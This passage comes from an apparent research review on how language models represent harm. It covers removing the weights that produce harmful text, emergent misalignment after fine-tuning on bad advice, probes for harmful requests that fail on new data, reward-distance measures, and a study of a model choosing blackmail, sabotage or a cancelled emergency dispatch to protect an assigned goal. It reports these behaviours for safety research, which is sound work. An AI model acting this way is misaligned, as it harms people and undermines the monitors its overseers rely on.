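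The researchers could impair Qwen2.5's ability to detect harmful requests without doing much other damage, but in Llama 3.1, accuracy at detecting harm, accuracy on trivia and the coherence of its writing all fell together. Llama's ability to detect harm therefore seems to depend on general language ability rather than a small separate set of weights. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can judge it. The sharing among kinds of harmful text may therefore be weak evidence of how models recognise harm.

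### How training changes the weights

Orgad and colleagues then asked why the ability to produce harmful text is separate from other abilities. They examined OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. At each stage, they measured how far they could reduce harmfulness without lowering accuracy on trivia by more than ten percentage points.

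| Stage just completed | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction when the model couldn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47.1% | Not measured |
| Further training on selected text | 54.7% | Not measured |
| Training on long documents | 77.6% | Not measured |
| Imitating example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

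After the model had learned to imitate example answers, removing the weights reduced harmful text mostly by making the model refuse more. Its refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and the reduction was much smaller when it couldn't refuse. After it had learned from preferred answers, removing the weights also damaged its ability to write harmful text. The final training stage made little further difference.

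Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, concentrates this ability in fewer weights. In a version of Mistral that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, the same limit on lost accuracy allowed a reduction of only 39.7% when the model couldn't refuse, which supports their conclusion. But the stages of OLMo's training differ in many ways, and the researchers accept that only a controlled experiment could show which difference matters. Model size also seems to matter, since they couldn't separate the abilities at all in a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.

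If alignment training creates the separation, these weights may belong together because the model learned to refuse certain requests, not because those requests are harmful. Orgad and colleagues found a side effect that fits this explanation. Developers train models to refuse some requests for financial advice, such as those about insider trading. After the researchers removed the weights, Llama 3.1 refused 70% of a set of harmless financial questions, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 began 73% of its responses with an apology, though it usually went on to answer.

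### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also caused other kinds of harm, an effect called emergent misalignment. This suggests that different kinds of harm have something in common inside a model.

Orgad and colleagues studied the effect by training models on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and about something other than the training subject. For example, a reckless investment tip didn't count if it came from a model trained on risky financial advice.

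They next looked for weights that supported the bad advice in one domain and removed them from the original model before training it. The model still learned to give bad advice in the training domain, but the behavior spread less to other domains. In most cases, removing weights identified from one domain also reduced the spread after training on another. So the spread depends partly on weights that the domains share.

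A model trained to give harmful advice in one domain may give it in others without having a single representation of harm. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues linked emergent misalignment to "persona features", patterns in a model's activations associated with the kind of character it is playing. A model trained on bad medical advice may learn to play a reckless or malicious adviser, and such a character would give bad financial advice too. The model would have to represent which investments are risky and which treatments are dangerous, but it could do so separately, with only the tendency to give bad advice shared between the domains.

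Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights for harmful text, instead of the ones found using bad advice, didn't reduce emergent misalignment. This suggests that misalignment doesn't spread between domains through the weights for harmful text. The result fits the persona explanation, though the domains could still share some other representation of harm.

Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation. Training a model to accept unsafe requests may mainly change its representation of refusal, which is similar across categories, and leave its more varied representations of harm unchanged. This would explain why accepting one kind of unsafe request leads to accepting others. It explains less well why a model would volunteer bad advice when the request is safe.

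### One signal, a family or several

A model might represent harm with a single direction, with related directions that share a component, or with a separate direction for each context. Suppose the activations for a harmful dose and a harmful transfer are each one unit away from those for harmless cases in the same context. We can then calculate how the transfer would score on a direction fitted to doses and on the average of the dose and transfer directions. Harmless cases score 0 on both.

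| Arrangement | Cosine between the two directions | Harmful transfer on the dose direction | Harmful transfer on the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Related directions | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Separate signals | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Illustration only: in the second row, each direction consists of a common part of length 0.8 and a part of its own of length 0.6, all at right angles to one another.*

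The average direction separates the harmful transfer from harmless cases under every arrangement, and by symmetry it does the same for the dose. A probe fitted to examples from both contexts could therefore do very well even if the model had two unrelated signals, because the probe could add them. With more contexts, each signal would contribute less to the average, and ordinary variation between prompts would eventually hide it.

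Testing whether a direction found in one context works in another is a better way to distinguish the arrangements. Of the studies here, Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2 comes closest to doing this for recognising harm. The direction for adult content worked perfectly on hate, harassment and violence, but the direction for political campaigning worked only a third of the time. The first result would be surprising if every category had a separate signal, and the second if they all shared one. The results fit best with related directions, some much closer than others. The evidence for a shared part is better for writing harmful text than for recognising it, because it comes from many pairs of categories and larger models.

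If models have related directions, the best proxy would use only the part those directions share. In the invented example, that part alone would score both harms at 0.8, and it would also work in a third context if harms there shared it. A direction fitted only to doses would include a part unrelated to harm elsewhere. Examples from several contexts would help a developer find the shared part, as long as the harmful examples didn't also have something irrelevant in common, such as a hostile tone.

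But the part that representations of different harms have in common could represent harm, wrongdoing or what developers have trained models to refuse. Requests for malware or for help in hurting someone usually involve all three, so it is hard to tell from experiments on such requests which one the common part represents. The difference would matter when an innocent request leads to harm, such as when an assistant asked to tidy a folder deletes the key to an archive. A signal for malicious or forbidden requests would not detect that harm.

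## How can one test whether a proxy tracks the same relation in a new context?

Researchers can use several tests to find out whether a proxy tracks harm, wrongdoing or what developers have trained models to refuse. They can try it on unseen data, compare cases that differ in only one respect, compare the directions or reward functions fitted in different contexts, or change the signal and observe what the system does. The tests later in this list generally reveal more about why a proxy works, but they are harder to carry out.

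### Unseen data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes for harmful requests to seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, from one of two collections of harmful requests. The researchers then tested the probes on collections they hadn't used in training. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly, from the worst model to the best.

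| Harmful prompts used in training | Held-back prompts from the same collections | New harmless prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes did much worse on the new harmful prompts than a coin toss, which would have got about half of them right. Using larger models didn't improve the results.

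Wang and colleagues also tried naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the words or short phrases in a prompt. On familiar collections, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Near-perfect accuracy on those collections is therefore weak evidence that a probe has detected anything beyond wording.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. The main experiments used 12 small models, three from each of four families: one with only its initial training, one trained to follow instructions, and one with the refusal direction removed. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The average AUROC was 0.982, and it was still between 0.961 and 0.979 on harmful prompts from two collections not used in the fitting.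 Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 in every family, so the score hardly depends on the model's tendency to refuse.

### How both results can hold

The most likely explanation is that the probes learned from different contrasts. ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions. A probe could tell them apart by their form, just as a reward could penalise either large or unconfirmed transfers when the two always occurred together. That would explain why AdvBench's harmful instructions ended up on the harmless side. Llorente-Saguer trained on both harmful and harmless instructions, so a probe could not separate them this way.

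Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, so a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer noticed this and removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

The two studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends on a threshold, which Wang and colleagues' probes carried over from training, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score 0, the harmful training prompts score 10 and the threshold is 5. If new harmful prompts all score 4, the probe classifies them all as harmless, but the AUROC is still 1 because they all score higher than the harmless prompts.

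Some of the collapse may therefore have come from scores that shifted without losing their order, but that can't explain all of it. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts. The flagged Dolly prompts must have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for the two collections could not have been above about 0.9.

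The choice of layer matters less. Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers of three models, and accuracy on AdvBench was between 23% and 46% at all of them. The difference also doesn't seem to come from where in the prompt they read the activations. They used the last token, and when Llorente-Saguer also used it, the average AUROC on four models was 0.972.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use. Most requests to an assistant are harmless, so a monitor has to keep false alarms rare. Llorente-Saguer therefore also measured how many harmful prompts each detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

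| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a separate classifier model | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier model | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Direction tuned to maximise AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| ShieldGemma, a separate classifier model | 0.939 | 30.4% |

*The two directions are averages over 12 models.*

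The tuned direction and the simple difference have nearly the same AUROC, but the shares of harmful prompts they catch differ by nine percentage points. Results also varied between models. The simple difference caught 53% of harmful prompts on one model and 87% on another. Even the better direction would be hard to rely on alone. Given a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones, it would catch about 800 of the harmful ones and raise 10,000 false alarms.

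Llorente-Saguer found that the safe prompts in XSTest were slightly easier to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary instructions were, for all three harmful collections. This is odd because the XSTest prompts contain alarming words, which should make them harder to separate. Perhaps the direction partly detects the difference between instructions and questions, since safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" are questions. Removing punctuation wouldn't remove that difference.

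If a proxy passes a test on unseen data, it isn't relying on shortcuts that the new data lack, but it may still rely on shortcuts present in both the new data and the training data. All the harmful datasets here consist of requests, so transfer between them is no evidence that a direction would detect a harmful outcome.

### Matched pairs

Wang and colleagues next had a language model replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones, without changing the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that tracked harm should have classified the new prompts as harmless. On three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as harmless, depending on the model and the training data.

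They then had the language model reword the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the reworded prompts correctly. The phrasing of the cleaned prompts had apparently triggered the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so alarming words could trigger false alarms too.

This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the success of the word-based classifiers, because the test changes meaning and phrasing separately. But the test was difficult for the probes. The cleaning instructions were to use harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, which produced strange phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A cleaned prompt could also differ by only one word from a prompt that the probe had learned to classify as harmful. The harmless training prompts came from another collection,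 so the probes had no training examples of harmless requests phrased that way. Including some cleaned prompts in training would be an easy remedy to try.

The models may well represent the difference between a bomb and bread. Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, and each model answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This seems plausible, but the test used the original collections, not the cleaned prompts, so a model that judged requests by their phrasing could also have done well.

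A proxy could get all of these pairs right by relying on a list of dangerous subjects that includes bombs but not bread. To rule that out, the harmful and harmless cases in each pair must have the same subject.

### A two-way test for harm

One test is to vary the grounds and the harm relation separately. Suppose an assistant recommends a drug and the patient dies, or it deletes a file and the owner can no longer open an archive. Each case has one version in which the person would have been fine without the assistant's action and another in which the same thing would have happened anyway. The table gives the scores we expect from four proxies, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.

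| Case | Alarming words | Bad outcome | Harm | Harm, but only in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies of the drug and would have lived without it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The patient dies of the disease, which the drug didn't affect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The archive won't open because the assistant deleted its key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The archive won't open because it was already corrupt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
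| **Average change when the relation changes** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average change when the grounds change** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Illustration only: the cases and scores are invented.*

A harm proxy should give the same answer in the first and third cases, which have different grounds but the same relation, and a different answer in the second, which has the same outcome as the first but a different relation. The proxy for words changes its answer between the first and third cases but not between the first and second. The proxy for outcomes gives the same answer in all three. The last proxy works for medicine but not for files, so it would pass if a developer tested only the first two cases.

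If the drug in the second case had killed the patient just before the disease would have, the case would resemble that of the loan shark who got to the shopkeeper before the thugs did, and philosophers would disagree about the right answer. Having the patient die of the disease avoids most of that dispute, though someone who holds the temporal account would still object, since the patient is worse off than before.

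The phrases "would have lived" and "would have died" could also give the answer away. A developer could instead explain in every prompt that patients with one blood marker recover without the drug but die if they take it, while those with another marker die either way. The case would mention only the patient's marker. In half the prompts, the developer would swap the meanings of the two markers, so that finding the answer requires both the marker and the explanation. This is the exclusive-or pattern from the four pain cases, so a classifier that adds up the weights of separate words can't solve it.

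A proxy that passed this test would respond to what would have happened otherwise, at least when the facts were stated. It might still fail when the assistant had to discover those facts by checking the backups. The test also covers only two contexts, so someone would have to repeat it with pensions, privacy and the other subjects the assistant deals with.

### The same score for the same harm

Real proxies produce a range of scores, so a developer also needs to know whether a score means the same thing in every context. Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in different countries. They call the property they want measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

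F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, w is the trait that the test is meant to measure, v is the person taking the test, and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know the trait, knowing who took the test should tell us nothing more about the score. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) extends the idea to AI, where a test should work in the same way across models, languages, domains and settings. For a harm proxy, w would be the amount of harm and v the context. A simple version is

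score = a + b × harm + error

If *b* is the same in every context but *a* may differ, the proxy has metric invariance, one of the weaker forms of invariance described in *Position* (2025). To use one threshold everywhere, a developer also needs *a* to be the same.

Suppose the four cases in the two-way test score 9, 5, 4 and 0, in the order of the table. The relation makes a difference of 4 points in both contexts, but *a* is 5 points higher in medicine, so no single threshold works for both. If the score is meant to measure severity, the equal gaps are also suspicious, because a death is much worse than a lost archive. The harmless cases are easier to check, because they should score the same whatever their subject.

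Checking *b* is harder because nobody can measure harm directly. Psychologists can't observe personality directly either, so they ask many questions and check whether the answers relate to one another in the same way in each group. A developer could run a similar check on a probe's score, ratings from the people affected and the cost of repairs. This assumes that the measures are related because they all reflect harm. If they all depended on how shocking a case sounded instead, they could pass the test without measuring harm.

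*Position* explains that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the two groups. Likewise, if a harm proxy failed such a test, we could not tell from the result whether the proxy was at fault or whether "harm" means something different in medicine and file management.

Language models can also fail in ways that people rarely do. Questionnaires often include reversed questions, so that someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which scores on ordinary and reversed questions correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The models tended to answer both kinds the same way, and this sort of bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in their answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. A developer who uses a language model to judge harm could check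 for the same bias by asking separately how harmful and how safe each action is.

Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* notes that even the survey index of human values behind its own benchmark lacks it across countries. How much invariance a developer needs depends on how they use the scores. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers have to establish invariance before they treat a difference between groups' scores as a real difference in the trait. So a developer needs it to conclude from average scores that an assistant does more harm with money than with medicine, but not just to rank dosing plans.

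### Comparing directions

Comparing the directions of two probes in activation space, such as one fitted to medical cases and another to files, may not reliably show whether they track the same signal. For four models trained to follow instructions, Llorente-Saguer summarised each prompt using either the highest value that each activation reached anywhere in the prompt or the activations at the last marker before the model's answer. The directions fitted to these two summaries were about 73° apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3), although both came from the same layer and both detected harmful prompts very well.

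Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-marker direction from the activations and refitted the detectors. Detection from the last marker got much worse, with AUROC falling by 0.19 to 0.40. Detection from the highest values hardly changed, so it doesn't depend much on the last-marker direction. But other researchers call the last-marker direction the refusal direction, so the angle between the two directions might only reflect the separation of harmfulness from refusal that Zhao and colleagues found. The two directions could also be two views of one underlying feature, a possibility Llorente-Saguer leaves open.

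The first summary makes the angle harder to interpret because it can take one activation from the third word and the next from the tenth. The resulting list may not match what the model computed at any single position. I wouldn't treat a large angle between directions found in such different ways as evidence that a model has two concepts of harm.

Comparing directions is more useful when the method stays the same. Fitting the same kind of direction before and after instruction tuning shows whether an old probe will still work. In three of the four model families, the direction turned by 17° to 39°, and the old one remained almost as good as a new one. In Gemma 3, it turned by 73°. At a 1% false alarm rate, the old direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, while a newly fitted one caught 75.1%, which shows that the information was still present but along a different direction.

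Plots of activations can also mislead by leaving out the direction along which harm varies. Wang and colleagues plotted the directions in which activations varied most and found that harmful prompts clustered with their cleaned versions. They took this as evidence that structure influences the activations more than meaning does. They may be right, but their plot could have missed a direction that tracks harm. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was almost at right angles to the direction in which harmless prompts varied most.

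Even a perfect match between two probes' directions would not show what the probes track, because probes that had both learned to detect questions instead of harm would also match very well.

### Comparing reward functions

Researchers can measure how far apart two reward functions are, even though a reward function has no single direction. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why training a system on each and comparing their behaviour can fail. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. A system trained on that reward still goes to A, so its behaviour looks correct. If A later becomes unavailable, the system goes to C, the user's last choice.

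Their measure, EPIC, compares the rewards themselves. It has two steps.

1. Remove differences that can't affect the best behaviour. A reward might pay a bonus for entering a room and take it back on leaving, for instance. In general, one can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which behaviour is best. Φ gives each state any value we like, and γ is the discount on future rewards. EPIC adjusts each reward by its own averages so that rewards differing only in this way become identical.
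2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen range of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for rewards that agree perfectly to 1 for exact opposites.

For example, A, B and C could have the values 2, 1 and 0 in the user's reward, and 2, 0 and 1 in the learned one. If every move counts equally and the reward depends only on where it leads, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC detects the disagreement about B and C even though neither system would go to B or C. Doubling all the learned values or adding 10 to them wouldn't change the distance.

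Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much value a system loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one, even if the effects of actions change. This requires the chosen range of moves to cover everything that a system following either reward would do. The limit is loose because it multiplies the distance by at least 16 and by the size of the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that, when the range is too wide, EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. In medicine, for example, EPIC might compare the rewards for a patient who goes from dead to healthy.

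*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards that take account of how the environment works and ignore differences that average out over the possible results of an action. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward can't do very badly by the other, and a large one guarantees that it can. No distance could give the second guarantee in every environment because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, every reward leads to equally good results if the next state is random whatever the system does. STARC distances can give that guarantee only because they assume a known environment, so a developer has to recalculate them whenever the effects of actions change.

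EPIC's guarantee is compatible with the theorem that every factual objective favours needless harm after some change in the effects of actions, because EPIC and STARC both assume that the true reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Counterfactual harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. When a patient dies on treatment 2, the state and the action don't determine whether he would have lived without it. Before using either method for harm, a developer would have to add the missing facts to the state, such as the blood markers in the two-way test.

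Both measures also need the true reward, or a good substitute for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one reward model on a large set of human judgements and using it as the standard for others. For harm, that would only measure how far a new proxy is from an old one. They add that without a standard, one can compare reward models made in different ways and put more trust in those that agree. But reward models trained on the same people's judgements could share the same mistakes.

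### Changing the signal

The tests so far check whether a signal matches harm. To find out whether the model uses the signal, one can intervene on it. Reply inversion does this for a single request. To do it across contexts, one can remove the weights found using one category of harm and then test the model on another. Llorente-Saguer accepts that probes alone can't identify the feature a model uses, and concludes that finding it takes either intervening on the activations or breaking them down into the model's separate features.

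In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) intervened on the stated choice of a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, instead of its activations. To find out how the model ranks harms, they first showed it pairs of harmful acts and used its answer probabilities to estimate which act it ranked as more severe. The acts ranged from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these comparisons into a severity score for each act.

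The scores agreed with the model's preference in 98% of pairs. Unlike the comparisons that usually train a reward model, these pairs compared acts from different contexts, so they put deception, sabotage and blackmail on a common scale. The agreement shows only that the model's ranking is consistent, not that it tracks harm, because a ranking by how alarming the acts sounded would fit one scale just as well.

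Jaipersaud and Creager then checked whether the scale predicted what the model would choose in 252 conflicts, each of which required it either to do something harmful or to give up an assigned goal. They also had it rank the goals by importance. Their formula was

leaning towards harm ≈ constant + weight₁ × importance of the goal − weight₂ × severity of the harm

The severity scale explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, and almost exactly as much when every conflict involving a particular harm was left out. Letting each category of harm shift the result raised the figure only to 59%, which suggests the scale works in much the same way across categories. Giving every goal and every harm its own adjustment raised it to 81%, so individual acts matter in ways the scale doesn't capture.

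For the intervention, the researchers inserted either the harmful choice or the refusal as the model's answer, then told the model to act by calling a software tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% of the time after the refusal, so the answer clearly affected the action. But the researchers didn't change the judgement of severity behind the answer, and the model may simply have been staying consistent with the answer it appeared to have given.

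The link between judgement and action was weaker when Jaipersaud and Creager made the settings more realistic by turning 94 of the conflicts into short stories and simulated office mailboxes.

| What the model had to do | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two answers | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action | 47.8% |
| Call a tool | 73.8% |
| Work in a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
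| Work in a mailbox, inferring the harmful option from the facts | 25.4% |
| Work in a mailbox, finding the facts as well | 2.8% |

*The first figure is an average probability. The others are shares of the model's responses.*

The conflicts were the same, yet the model did harm far more often when it had to call a tool than when it had to describe what it would do. A proxy that had passed every test on written answers could therefore underestimate how much harm an assistant does with tools. In 84% of the runs in the last row, the model neither did the harm nor declined to do it, so the low figure there isn't reassuring. All these results come from one model. Jaipersaud and Creager also cite other research in which forced choices didn't match what models wrote freely.

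A stronger test would combine this kind of intervention with the two-way cases. A developer could fit a direction to the difference between the two patients, then add it to the model's activations while the model decides whether to delete the key to a corrupt archive. If the direction encodes harm in general, adding it should make the model more reluctant to delete the key, and subtracting it should make the model more willing to delete a key that still works. A direction for general caution would have the same effects, so the developer would also need to test decisions that call for caution when nobody stands to lose anything, such as whether to guess the answer to a trivia question. A harm direction should not change those decisions.
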